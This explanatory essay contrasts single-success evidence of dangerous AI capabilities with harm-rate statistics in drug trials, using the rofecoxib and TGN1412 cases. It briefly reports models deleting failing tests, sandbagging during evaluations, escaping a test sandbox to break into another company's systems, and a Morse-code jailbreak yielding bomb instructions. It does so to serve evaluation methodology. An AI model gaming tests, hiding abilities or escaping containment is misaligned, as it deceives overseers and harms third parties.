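# Existence proofs of dangerous AI capability and harm rates in drug trials

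## Showing that something can happen and measuring how often it does

Drug makers and AI developers both test their products for harm before release, but they tend to collect different kinds of evidence. In a drug trial, researchers measure rates of harm, for example by comparing how often heart attacks occur among patients who took the drug and among patients who took a placebo (an inert treatment). A test for a dangerous capability of an AI model, such as breaking into a computer network, can end after one recorded success, because one success is enough to show that the model can do it.

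An *existence proof* is an observation that shows something can happen, but not how often. An *incidence rate* is the number of new harmful events divided by the number of people or runs exposed, or by the total time of exposure. Six strokes among 2,000 patients in one year is an incidence rate of 3 per 1,000 patients per year. Neither field relies on only one kind of evidence. Regulators have withdrawn drugs because of a few cases, and some questions about AI models can only be answered with a rate.

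### What one success proves

A model can do X if at least one attempt would succeed, so a single success proves the capability. Even a thousand failures don't rule it out, because an attempt nobody has made might succeed. Neither result is enough to determine how often X happens, though a string of failures does put an upper limit on the frequency under the test conditions.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations, meaning structured tests of what a model does, can establish a lower bound on its abilities but never an upper bound. A completed task, they write, "conclusively establishes the presence of those capabilities".

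A single success shows that a model has a capability only if the success is genuine. A model has a 25% chance of guessing the right answer from four options. The question may also have been in its training data, the scoring program may have accepted a wrong answer, or a human operator may have supplied the hard step. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, quantifies this doubt. If a test procedure reports a false success with probability ε, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by about 1/ε. With a false-positive rate of 5%, the factor is 20, so a tester who began at odds of one to four ends at five to one. If other people can check every step of the success, ε is far smaller than 5%.

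### Capability, propensity and elicitation

*Capability* is what a model can do when someone competently directs it to. A model that can write a working program for breaking into computers at an expert's request has that capability even if no ordinary user asks for one. *Propensity* is how often a model does something in a given setting without being told to. If a programmer asks a model to repair faulty code, and in 4 out of 100 runs it deletes the tests that expose the fault, its propensity to do so in that setting is about 4%.

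*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, points out that a model can obediently help a criminal, which makes it dangerous without being disobedient. A model can also break rules in an attempt to be helpful and do no great damage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a completed task gives little evidence of when a system will attempt it or how reliably it will succeed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also separates capability from propensity, defining misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions.

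A single incident can prove that something is possible, but it is weaker evidence of how often it happens. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. This shows that the models were capable of the attack and that such an attack can happen without anyone ordering it. Estimating the models' propensity to do this would also require knowing in how many comparable runs they could have done it but did not.

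*Elicitation* means bringing out a model's best performance through prompting, tools, computing budget and repeated attempts. Barnett and Thiergart give an early example from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of hacking skill. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the benchmark's buffer overflow flaws, bugs in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. With it, the model exploited 71% of the flaws in a single attempt and 100% with several attempts.

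The 5% described GPT-4 Turbo together with one way of using it, and anyone who had read it as a property of the model alone would have been wrong by a factor of fourteen. Kaur adds that the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling method also affect such a number. Failures are weak evidence of inability mainly because they depend on these choices. More trials with the same poor tools would only have made the 5% estimate more precise.

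A model may also understate its harmful abilities during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) calls for research on evaluations that still work when a model can tell that it is being tested and may sandbag.

### Why one heart attack proves less than one completed task

Suppose a 62-year-old man takes a new drug for six months and has a heart attack. The drug may not be the cause, since some men his age have heart attacks without it. The *background rate* is how often an event occurs without the drug or the AI model. If 1% of such patients have a heart attack in a year regardless of treatment, doctors should expect about ten heart attacks among 1,000 patients in that time even when the drug is harmless. If the drug doubles the risk, they should expect about twenty, and a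 patient's file may not show whether the drug caused his heart attack. Doctors also can't go back and see what would have happened to him without the drug.

A trial that gives a second group of patients a placebo allows a direct comparison with the background rate of adverse events, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995), a guideline on how many patients a company should study. Without that group, it is harder to judge what caused the events.

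*Statistical power* is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if the effect is real. A small trial may not include even one case of a rare harm. If a drug harms 1 patient in 1,000, a trial with 100 treated patients has less than a 10% chance of including anyone it harms. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024) warn in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* that most trials have too little power for questions of harm, because companies size them to show that the drug works.

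A *confidence interval* is the range of true values compatible with the data at a stated level, usually 95%. Hammad and colleagues cite a study that estimated that newborns whose mothers took antidepressants during pregnancy had 6.1 times the usual risk of a rare circulatory disorder, with a 95% interval from 2.2 to 16.8. A later study estimated 2.4 times the usual risk, which is consistent with the first result because it lies inside that interval.

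A completed task in a model's log needs much less of this apparatus. The log records the model's commands and their output, so a reader can follow a break-in step by step and see which command gave the model access. Testers can restore the starting state and run the model again, or remove a tool to find out whether the success depended on it. The background rate is also close to zero for most tasks worth worrying about, because random commands do not take over a network.

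The background rate matters again when a test involves a person using the model. *Uplift* is how much a model raises a person's success at a task above what that person achieves without it. If a novice completes a laboratory procedure with a chatbot's help, no one can tell from the log whether the same novice would have managed with a search engine. Measuring uplift therefore requires a comparison group, just as a drug trial needs one to account for heart attacks that would have happened without the drug.

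### When nothing has happened: the rule of three

Tests often end with no event. If doctors treat 100 patients and none has a seizure, or testers run a model 100 times and it never succeeds, the observed rate is zero. The true rate may well be higher, and a short calculation gives the highest plausible rate.

Let p be the true probability of the event in one trial, and let the n trials be independent. The probability that one trial passes without the event is 1 − p, so the probability that all n do is $(1-p)^n$. The larger p is, the more surprising a clean series becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean series would have only a 5% chance:

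$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking natural logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$. When p is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very nearly −p, so np ≈ 3, and therefore

$$p \approx 3/n$$

This is the *rule of three*. Solving the first equation without the shortcut gives the exact bound, $p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) recommends this bound for the small studies that first test a new treatment in patients.

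| Trials without an event | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,500 | 0.20% | 0.20% |

At ten trials the shortcut is visibly off because it works only for small probabilities, and 26% is not small. The logarithm of 1 − 0.259 is −0.30, not −0.259. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) states the rule only for n above 30. Its intended readers were surgeons, some of whom were then reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications.

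In its guideline on long-term drugs for conditions that do not threaten life, the European Medicines Agency accepts 100 patients treated for a full year, because seeing no serious reaction among them gives reasonable assurance that the incidence is no greater than 3%. The agency expects about 1,500 people to have taken the drug in total, including short courses. If none of the 1,500 suffers a particular harm, a rate of 1 in 500 is still possible, and the agency does not expect trials to characterise harms rarer than 1 in 1,000.

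How useful an upper bound is depends on the background rate. The cancer drug cisplatin permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients at some doses, so Carter and Woolson calculate that if seven patients given an added protective treatment all keep their hearing, that is enough to conclude, at 90% confidence, that the treatment brings the rate below 31%. Liver failure is much rarer. Hammad and colleagues imagine 6,000 patients followed for six months each, or 3,000 patient-years, without a case. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 per 1,000 patient-years. If the background rate is 1 per 100,000 patient-years, the drug could multiply the risk of liver failure nearly a hundredfold and still be consistent with the absence of cases.

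The formula also assumes that any event would have been noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers who read that "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. If detection is poor in a drug trial, or elicitation is poor in a model test, the formula bounds only the rate of *observed* events, which may be far below the rate that matters.

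### What repeated attempts do to a small probability

The same expression, turned round, gives the chance of at least one success. If all m attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^m$, then at least one succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^m$$

If a model succeeds in 1% of independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 9.6% in 10 attempts, 63.4% in 100, and 99.996% in 1,000. A success rate too low to be useful to a customer can therefore be enough for an attacker who has computing time to spare and only needs to get in once.

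Suppose testers see no success in 100 runs, and the true rate is at the upper bound of 2.95%. Another 100 runs would then have a 95% chance of including at least one success. This probability is the same for any number of runs n, because the bound is defined as the rate at which n runs have a 5% chance of producing no success. Testers who see no success in one series therefore cannot rule out, at the usual level of confidence, that a second series of the same length would very probably include one.

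The upper bound is the worst rate compatible with the data and seldom the most likely one, so it is not a forecast. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) caution that using the 95% bound in later calculations to be conservative can lead to worse decisions. They advise people to use everything else they know about the event.

Independence matters here too. Suppose a model always solves one of 100 tasks and never solves the other 99. Its average success rate is 1%, but a thousand attempts at a randomly chosen task still have only a 1% chance of producing a success, because every attempt at the same task has the same result. The formula assumes that each attempt fails by chance, so it overstates the danger when the model fails because it lacks something the task requires. An attacker must also recognise the attempt that worked and avoid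 detection during the failed ones.

### Sampling and searching

To estimate an average, researchers need cases that resemble the population they care about. A drug trial that enrolled only the patients most likely to react would exaggerate the drug's harm, and one that left out the old and the sick might hide it. The same applies to test questions. If a model answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly, Barnett and Thiergart would expect it to get about 60% of further questions from that set right, but the problems real attackers work on don't come from that set.

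A *red team*, by contrast, deliberately searches for a model's failures or dangerous abilities, dropping approaches that don't work and pursuing those that begin to. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a model that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code, which people discovered only after its release. Hardly any ordinary users write in Morse code, so a random sample of real conversations would have put the rate of this failure near zero, while a red team that thought of Morse code would have put it near 100%. Both figures would be correct, because the sample measures what happens to users in general and the red team's search shows what a determined person can get.

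Treating the results of a search as if they came from a sample can produce a misleadingly low upper bound. The *trial unit* is whatever counts as one independent trial: a patient, a prompt, a run or a whole testing campaign. If an expert sends a model a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last answer, Kaur counts this as one trial. If all hundred fail and the expert uses n = 100 in the rule of three, the upper bound on the success rate is 3%. With n = 1, the exact formula gives 95%, which is almost uninformative.

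A failed search for a dangerous ability can still be evidence that a model lacks it, if there is reason to think the search would have found it. Testers can check this by giving the red team a *positive control*, a model known to have the ability, and seeing whether the team can bring it out. The team's failure on a new model deserves some weight if it succeeds on the control nine times in ten, but hardly any if it succeeds one time in ten. Laboratories routinely build such reference models, according to Kaur, but almost none publish how often their testers succeed against them.

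A good score on the control shows how well the red team handles a known case, but assessing misuse risk requires comparing the red team with attackers. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a search can support a claim of low misuse risk only if the evaluators are better than the attackers at finding what the model can do. Evaluators may have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training or the freedom to train it further on the dangerous task. They lose most of these advantages if a developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or someone steals them.

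## Rofecoxib: a drug harm that only a comparison of rates could show

Merck sold the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx from 1999 until September 2004, then withdrew it because of its main danger, a higher risk of heart attacks and strokes. Even the most skilled search through patients' files could not have uncovered this danger, because heart attacks are already common at the age when many people need a daily painkiller. Regulators have withdrawn some drugs on the basis of a few case reports, but mostly for injuries that patients rarely suffer without the drug.

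Merck developed rofecoxib to relieve pain with less harm to the stomach. Older painkillers such as naproxen block two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. COX-1 helps protect the stomach lining and lets blood platelets clump, while COX-2 drives pain and inflammation. Blocking both relieves pain but can cause ulcers and bleeding. Rofecoxib selectively blocks COX-2, so it ought to relieve pain as well as naproxen does and cause fewer ulcers.

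### VIGOR: more heart attacks than with naproxen

To test this, Bombardier, Laine and colleagues (2000), in *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*, randomly assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to one drug or the other. In this trial, called VIGOR, 4,047 patients took 50 mg of rofecoxib a day, twice the highest dose the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved for long-term use, and 4,029 took 500 mg of naproxen twice a day. The median follow-up was nine months.

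Ulcers, bleeding and similar stomach events affected 56 patients on rofecoxib and 121 on naproxen. The relative risk, which is the risk on rofecoxib divided by the risk on naproxen, was 0.5 (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 0.6).

Heart attacks, however, were more common with rofecoxib (0.4%) than with naproxen (0.1%). Bombardier and colleagues presented this as a benefit of naproxen, with a relative risk of 0.2 (0.1 to 0.7). Equivalently, patients on rofecoxib had at least four times as many heart attacks as those on naproxen.

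A ratio of heart attack rates between two active drugs does not show which drug changed the risk. If naproxen has no effect on the heart, rofecoxib multiplied the risk at least fourfold, but if rofecoxib has no effect, naproxen prevented at least three in four heart attacks. Each explanation had a possible biological mechanism. Naproxen hinders platelets from clumping, which might prevent clots. Rofecoxib blocks COX-2, which produces most of the body's prostacyclin. Because prostacyclin widens blood vessels and keeps platelets from clumping, blocking COX-2 might promote clots.

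A placebo group would have separated the two explanations. Merck ran no long placebo-controlled trial in patients with pain because enrolling patients would have been hard, according to a company representative cited by the trade publication Pink Sheet. The drug's label therefore left the question open. In PBS's *Merck CEO Ray Gilmartin*, Merck's chief executive at the time summarised the label's three possible explanations as chance, a lower risk with naproxen and a higher risk with rofecoxib.

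Chance belonged on that list because the trial was not designed to study heart attacks. Independent committees, unaware of who took which drug, had reviewed the cardiovascular events for a future pooled analysis, but the trial's design specified no separate analysis of them. If researchers compare 20 unrelated kinds of harm at the 5% level and the drugs do not differ, they have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Researchers can limit this problem by specifying the important harms in advance, and they can check an unplanned result with a second trial.

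*Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (Jüni, Nartey and colleagues, 2004) estimated naproxen's protective effect by combining 11 observational studies, which compared people who did and did not take the drug without assigning treatment. Naproxen users had 0.86 times the heart attack risk of non-users, with an interval from 0.75 to 0.99. Observational studies can mislead because people who take a drug differ in other ways from those who don't, and the studies that Merck funded tended to show more protection than the others. Even so, the largest reduction in that interval, 25%, is far below the 75% or more that would be needed for naproxen alone to explain the VIGOR result.

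### Three missing heart attacks

The VIGOR article also left out three heart attacks, all in the rofecoxib group. Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), who were editors of the journal that published it, *The New England Journal of Medicine*, disclosed the omission in *Expression of Concern*. Including those cases raises the count from 17 against 4 to 20 against 4, and the relative risk from 4.25 (1.39 to 17.37) to 5.00 (1.68 to 20.13).

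The omission barely changed the overall result, but it mattered more for one reassuring finding. About 4% of the patients were not taking low-dose aspirin even though the FDA's criteria called for it because of their history, such as an earlier heart attack or stroke. This group had eight heart attacks, all on rofecoxib. Among the other patients, Bombardier and colleagues reported rates of 0.2% and 0.1% and called the difference not significant, which suggested that the danger was confined to people who should have been on aspirin. The missing cases were all among these other patients, and including them changes the count from 9 against 4 to 12 against 4 and the relative risk from 2.25 to 3.00.

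Merck (2005) replied that the article had accurately described the results at a cut-off date fixed in advance, and that the three heart attacks came later. A fixed cut-off is sound because it stops researchers from choosing whichever date makes their drug look best. But Curfman and colleagues cite an internal memorandum showing that at least two of the authors knew of the three heart attacks four and a half months before publication.

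Bombardier and colleagues also appear to have counted stomach events over a longer period than heart attacks. They report 121 stomach events on naproxen at a rate of 4.5 per 100 patient-years, which implies about 2,690 patient-years of observation. Curfman and colleagues estimate that the published heart attacks on naproxen came from only 2,316 patient-years, and give 2,699 for the fuller count. A fair comparison of benefit and harm requires both counts to be complete to the same date.

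### APPROVe: the comparison with placebo

The placebo comparison came from APPROVe, a trial of whether rofecoxib would prevent polyps in the large bowel. Participants had a history of polyps but did not need a daily painkiller, so a control group could take a placebo for three years. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) reported the trial's cardiovascular results in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*. The researchers had planned from the start to monitor cardiovascular events, and outside experts who did not know which treatment each participant had received decided which events to count.

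| | VIGOR | APPROVe |
|---|---|---|
| Patients, rofecoxib v comparator | 4,047 v 4,029 | 1,287 v 1,299 |
| Daily dose of rofecoxib | 50 mg | 25 mg |
| Comparator | Naproxen, 500 mg twice daily | Placebo |
| Duration | Median follow-up 9.0 months | Mean treatment 2.4 v 2.6 years |
| Event | Heart attack | Any confirmed thrombotic event |
| Events, rofecoxib v comparator | 20 v 4 (17 v 4 at the article's cut-off) | 46 v 26 |
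| Relative risk (95% interval) | 5.00 (1.68 to 20.13) | 1.92 (1.19 to 3.11) |

In APPROVe, thrombotic events (those caused by blood clots) included heart attacks, strokes and unstable angina. The rates were 1.50 per 100 patient-years with rofecoxib and 0.78 with placebo, or one extra event for about every 140 patients treated for a year. The trial ended on 30 September 2004, about two months early, on the advice of the safety board and the steering committee. Merck announced the drug's withdrawal the same day.

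The rofecoxib group had 46 events in 3,059 patient-years, compared with about 24 expected at the placebo rate. A doctor who read all 46 files could not have told which events were the 22 or so in excess and which would have happened anyway.

### How many patients it takes to see a doubling

VIGOR had three times as many patients as APPROVe, yet it could not settle whether rofecoxib doubled the risk in patients without a history of heart disease or stroke. To see why, suppose that a drug raises the proportion of patients who have a heart attack from 0.1% to 0.2%. The standard approximation for the number of patients needed in each group is

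$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, which would raise a false alarm in either direction 5% of the time if the drug had no effect. The 0.84 corresponds to a statistical power of 80%. With p₁ = 0.001 and p₂ = 0.002, the bracket equals 0.002995 and the denominator is 0.000001, so n is about 23,500 and the trial needs about 47,000 patients in all. If the proportions were 1% and 2%, detecting the same doubling would take about 2,300 patients per group.

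Most of those 47,000 patients stay well. The trial's power comes from the expected number of heart attacks, about 23 in one group and 47 in the other, or 70 in total. APPROVe had 72 events from only 2,586 patients, because it ran for years and counted more kinds of event. VIGOR had 24 heart attacks, enough to reveal a fivefold difference but too few to detect a doubling reliably.

The European Medicines Agency's guideline on long-term drugs, known internationally as ICH E1, sets out how many people the agency expects companies to study before approval. The total is 1,500, about a sixteenth of the treated group in the calculation above. Of these, 300 to 600 should take the drug for six months, and only 100 for a full year.

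By the rule of three, a harm that appears in none of 600 patients over six months may still affect 1 in 200 during that time. A harm that takes longer than a year to develop can go undetected in the programme. The rule of three is useful for harms that would stand out, such as a rare form of liver failure. An increase in heart attacks is harder to detect, because a few cases would look like ordinary bad luck. At the rate on rofecoxib in VIGOR, about 0.74 per 100 patient-years, there is a 48% chance that 100 patients treated for a year would have no heart attacks at all.

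### Why "no significant difference" is not evidence of safety

A difference between treatments is statistically significant at the 5% level if a difference at least as large would occur less than 5% of the time when the treatments have the same effect. A non-significant result can therefore mean either that the drug makes little difference or that the trial recorded too few events to show the difference it makes.

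VIGOR had about 3,900 patients in each group who had no reason to take aspirin. By the formula above, a trial of that size would find no significant difference about 80% of the time even if the drug doubled the risk from 0.1% to 0.2%. Five such trials in a row would all miss the doubling about a third of the time. A small trial of whether AI assistance helps novices with dangerous laboratory work can miss a real effect for the same reason.

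For those patients, Curfman and colleagues calculate a relative risk of 2.25 at the article's cut-off, with a confidence interval from 0.63 to 10.02. The data were compatible with anything from a reduction in risk of about a third to a tenfold increase, which is more informative than the verdict that the difference was not significant. Adding the three missing heart attacks gives an interval from 0.91 to 12.78, which is still not significant but gives little reassurance.

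When Merck withdrew rofecoxib, it said it had found no excess risk in the first 18 months of the APPROVe trial. In an unplanned analysis, Bresalier and colleagues counted 22 events with rofecoxib and 20 with placebo in that period, then 24 and 6 in the next 18 months. The relative risk for the first 18 months was 1.18, but its confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.15, so the data did not rule out a doubling of risk from the first day.

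To claim safety, researchers would have to decide in advance how large an increase in risk they would tolerate, then show that the whole confidence interval lies below it. If they would tolerate any increase smaller than 50%, the upper limit for the relative risk must be under 1.5. The upper limits for the low-risk patients in VIGOR and for the first 18 months of APPROVe were both well above that.

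Guidance on reporting harms has since become stricter. Under CONSORT Harms 2022, a checklist for articles on randomised trials, authors should define the harms they planned to measure and describe how and when they assessed them. If they report a harm they had not planned to study, they should explain how they identified and selected it. They should give results for each group, with an effect size and its precision, and account for any outcomes they leave out. The VIGOR article gave heart attacks as rounded percentages without the number of cases, so readers could not easily notice that three were missing. Better reporting doesn't increase a trial's statistical power, but it gives other researchers the numbers they need to combine its results with those of other trials.

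### What the pooled trials showed by 2000

Pooling trials that are each too small to answer a question can provide enough events to answer it. Jüni and colleagues pooled 18 randomised trials of rofecoxib in 25,273 patients with arthritis or back pain. Their cumulative meta-analysis recalculated the combined result each time data from another trial became available, showing what anyone pooling the data could have known at each date.

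Before the VIGOR data were added, the pooled trials had recorded 16 heart attacks among 5,193 patients and showed no sign of a difference. By the end of 2000 they had recorded 52 among 20,742 patients, and the relative risk was 2.30 (confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). Jüni and colleagues concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier.

KFF Health News' *Problems With Vioxx Were Known Four Years Before Drug Was Withdrawn* reports that Merck called the study "not comprehensive or new" and said it left out two important studies. The company insisted it had been vigilant in monitoring and disclosing the drug's cardiovascular safety. Merck had some grounds for saying the study was not comprehensive, since Jüni and colleagues had restricted their analysis to pain conditions. According to Bresalier and colleagues, a pooled analysis that included trials in Alzheimer's disease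 had shown no excess cardiovascular risk.

The choice of comparator is a more serious difficulty. VIGOR alone supplied 24 of the 52 heart attacks, so the earlier question about naproxen also applies to the pooled result. When Jüni and colleagues split the trials by comparator, the relative risk was 2.93 against naproxen but only 1.04 against placebo, with an interval from 0.34 to 3.12. They attributed the variation to chance because it was not significant (p = 0.41). But with only 64 heart attacks divided among three kinds of comparator, the test had little power, and its result is no better evidence of "no difference" than the non-significant result in VIGOR. Their estimate of naproxen's own effect is a stronger argument, because it doesn't depend on splitting so few events.

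A later analysis avoided the comparison with naproxen by pooling only placebo-controlled trials. According to HealthDay's *Rofecoxib cardiovascular risk apparent in late 2000*, 21 of the 30 trials were complete by December 2000, and in those the rate of death or clot-related events was 2.18 times as high with rofecoxib as with placebo. The estimate was 1.35 times with data to June 2001 and 1.43 times by September 2004. In *'Nothing is more important than patient safety'*, a letter to *The Irish Times*, Merck objected that the researchers were paid consultants to lawyers suing it and that their methods were unreliable. The consulting work is a reason to check the analysis, but it does not show an error. The fall from 2.18 to 1.35 within six months shows how unsteady an early pooled estimate can be. By the end of 2000 the evidence justified serious alarm and a proper test against placebo, but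 the size of the risk was still uncertain.

Merck's own pooled analyses had been more reassuring. Bresalier and colleagues describe one of 23 trials with more than 28,000 patients, in which risk was not significantly higher than with placebo or with painkillers other than naproxen. Jüni and colleagues suggest that this analysis may have hidden the harm because it combined heart attacks with strokes and cardiovascular deaths. In their own pooled data, the relative risk was 2.24 for heart attacks but 1.02 for strokes. A broad outcome yields more events, but including events that the drug does not affect makes the combined ratio smaller, so researchers need to choose the outcome before they see the results.

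Estimating harm from a relative risk also requires the background rate among the people who take the drug. In the trials' control groups, the median rate was 1.45 heart attacks per 1,000 patient-years, partly because most trials admitted few people with heart disease. Among middle-aged and elderly patients in Tennessee's Medicaid programme, where more than 40% of rofecoxib users had a history of cardiovascular disease, the rate was 11.6 per 1,000. Jüni and colleagues calculate that the same relative risk means one extra heart attack a year for every 556 patients like those in the trials, and one for every 70 patients like those in Tennessee.

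## Drugs withdrawn on case reports: when a few patients are enough

Researchers needed trials with thousands of patients to show that rofecoxib caused heart attacks. Most drugs withdrawn for causing harm were withdrawn on much weaker evidence. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) graded the best evidence available before each withdrawal. For 330 of the 462 products (71%), the best evidence was case reports, which are accounts of individual patients who fell ill after taking a drug. Randomised trials or systematic reviews were the best evidence for only 33.

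The 71% somewhat overstates the role of isolated cases, because the same grade also covers case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease with people who don't. Regulators have also come to rely less on case reports. Case reports were the best evidence for 58 of the 68 withdrawn products launched in the 1950s (85%), 27 of the 45 launched in the 1990s (60%), and 9 of the 26 launched from 2000 to 2008 (35%). The last group is small, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 54%, but even the upper end is far below the 1950s figure.

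A list of withdrawals can't show how often case reports are right, because it leaves out drugs that stayed on sale despite similar reports. But the study does show that such evidence can be disputed. The median time from the first report of a reaction to the first withdrawal was six years, or three for drugs launched after 1960. Only 43 products were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in just one country. Onakpoya and colleagues attribute such differences between countries partly to the difficulty of establishing what caused a reaction. However, they did not know where each product had been approved, so some of the 179 may never have been sold anywhere else.

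### When one patient is enough

One well-documented case can establish that a drug caused an injury if the injury could hardly have happened without the drug. *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence* (Aronson and Hauben, 2006) describes four types of injury for which this is true.

The injury may consist of the drug itself. Triamterene, a diuretic, can form kidney stones. If a stone is mostly triamterene, the drug either caused it or contributed heavily. A stone with only a little triamterene is much weaker evidence, since the drug may have settled on an existing stone.

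The location of the damage can be just as specific. Some cancer drugs injure the tissue around the injection site if they leak out of the vein. Aspirin held in the mouth can cause an ulcer where it touches the lining.

Sometimes doctors can confirm the cause with a test on the patient. If they suspect that a drug makes someone's skin react to light, they can apply a cream containing the drug to some patches of skin and the same cream without the drug to others, then shine ultraviolet light on half the patches in each group. The patches that don't get both the drug and the light serve as controls. If the skin reacts only where it had both, neither the cream nor the light alone can be the cause.

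A patient can catch an infection from a vaccine made of live microbes or from a contaminated batch of a drug. Aronson and Hauben accept such a case as definitive evidence that the product caused the infection only if the microbe in the patient proves to be the same as the one in the product.

In all these cases the background rate of the exact injury is practically zero. Nobody develops a triamterene stone without taking triamterene, so researchers don't need to count such stones among untreated people. Aronson and Hauben acknowledge that estimating how often the drug causes them would still take a separate study. They also suggest using these injuries as positive controls for the systems that monitor side effects.

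### Giving the drug again

When the injury carries no such trace, doctors can stop the drug to see whether the symptoms fade (*dechallenge*), then give it again to see whether they return (*rechallenge*).

Suppose people get a certain rash by chance in 1% of weeks. A patient gets it in her first week on a drug, it clears when she stops, and it comes back in the first week of each of two later courses. The probability of getting both recurrences by chance is 1% × 1%, or 1 in 10,000. The original rash doesn't count, because it's why her doctor suspected the drug.

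The weak point of this calculation is the 1%, which is an average over many people. If this patient gets a rash in three weeks out of ten anyway, the probability of two coincidences rises to 9%. Giving her a placebo in some weeks would show how often she gets the rash without the drug. According to Aronson and Hauben, a positive rechallenge is stronger evidence if the doctor compares the drug with a placebo, or if the patient doesn't know that she is taking the drug again. Otherwise a patient may get a headache or nausea just because she expects it.

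Rechallenge works best for harms that go away when treatment stops and reliably return when the same patient takes the drug again. It would have been useless for rofecoxib, because most patients who took the drug again would not have had a heart attack. It is also unethical if the reaction could kill, whereas testers can rerun an AI model from the same starting point without injuring anyone.

### TGN1412: six volunteers out of six

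On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men in London took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody intended for autoimmune diseases and leukaemia. Six received the drug and two received a saline placebo. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006) treated the six in intensive care and describe their cases in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*. Five developed a severe headache, typically an hour after the infusion, and all six had muscle pain in the lower back. Their blood pressure fell after about four hours. Within 16 hours all six were critically ill, with injured lungs, failing kidneys and disordered blood clotting. All six survived, although two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16. The two men on placebo were unharmed, according to *Learning from the TGN1412 trial*.

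The conventional analysis of so small a trial is Fisher's exact test. It gives the probability of so clean a split if the drug made no difference and the same six men would have fallen ill anyway. The number of ways to choose which two of the eight men receive the placebo is

$$\binom{8}{2} = \frac{8 \times 7}{2} = 28$$

Only one of these choices gives the placebo to exactly the two men who stayed well, so p = 1/28, or about 0.036.

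The actual randomisation allowed fewer possibilities. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), the plan was to give the placebo to one of the first four men and one of the last four. That leaves 4 × 4 = 16 possible allocations and a p-value of 1/16, or 0.0625, which is not significant at the 5% level.

Yet nobody doubted that the drug was to blame. Senn (2007), in *Lessons from TGN 1412*, points out that Fisher's test does not use the extremely low background rate of such events. The p-value would be the same if the six men had had mild headaches, which are common enough on placebo to make the comparison worthwhile. Senn (2008), in *Lessons from TGN1412 and TARGET*, adds that insisting on an unbiased estimate, one that is right on average over many repetitions, leads to absurd conclusions in a trial this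 small.

A rough calculation shows how much the background rate matters. Suppose that 1 healthy young man in 100,000 develops multi-organ failure on any given day, which is surely an overestimate, and that a sceptic had put the chance that TGN1412 would cause it in everyone who took the dose at 1 in 1,000. A single case would multiply the odds that the drug was the cause by 100,000, from about 1:1,000 to about 100:1. Kaur's calculation for successes in AI tests works the same way, with the false-positive rate in place of the background rate.

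One ill volunteer would therefore have been nearly enough evidence of harm. But all six men had their infusions within about an hour, and the earliest recorded headache came 50 minutes after an infusion, too late to spare most of the others. The Royal Statistical Society recommended that researchers justify the interval between volunteers in such trials, so that they can see early signs of harm and stop the trial before the next person receives the drug.

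A near-zero background rate makes coincidence implausible, but all six men could still have shared another cause, such as contamination or an overdose. Sabotage was plausible enough to justify a report to the police. Regulators tested TGN1412 from the same batch and found no contamination and no error in how it had been made or given. The two men on placebo went through the same procedure without falling ill, which is evidence against an environmental cause.

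The timing also pointed to the drug. The first of the six men received his infusion at 8:00 and the last at 9:00, and back pain began between 57 and 95 minutes after each man's own infusion, a spread of 38 minutes. If something in the clinic had affected them all at the same moment, the interval would have been an hour longer for the first man than for the last.

The reaction also fitted what was known about the drug. TGN1412 directly stimulates T cells, a type of white blood cell, through a receptor called CD28. Stimulated T cells can release cytokines, signalling proteins that promote inflammation. The median blood level of the cytokine tumour necrosis factor alpha rose from 2.8 to 1,760 picograms per millilitre within an hour, and to 4,676 within four hours. Before the trial, an immunologist had told the ethics committee that the drug might cause this kind of reaction, but had rated the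 risk as low.

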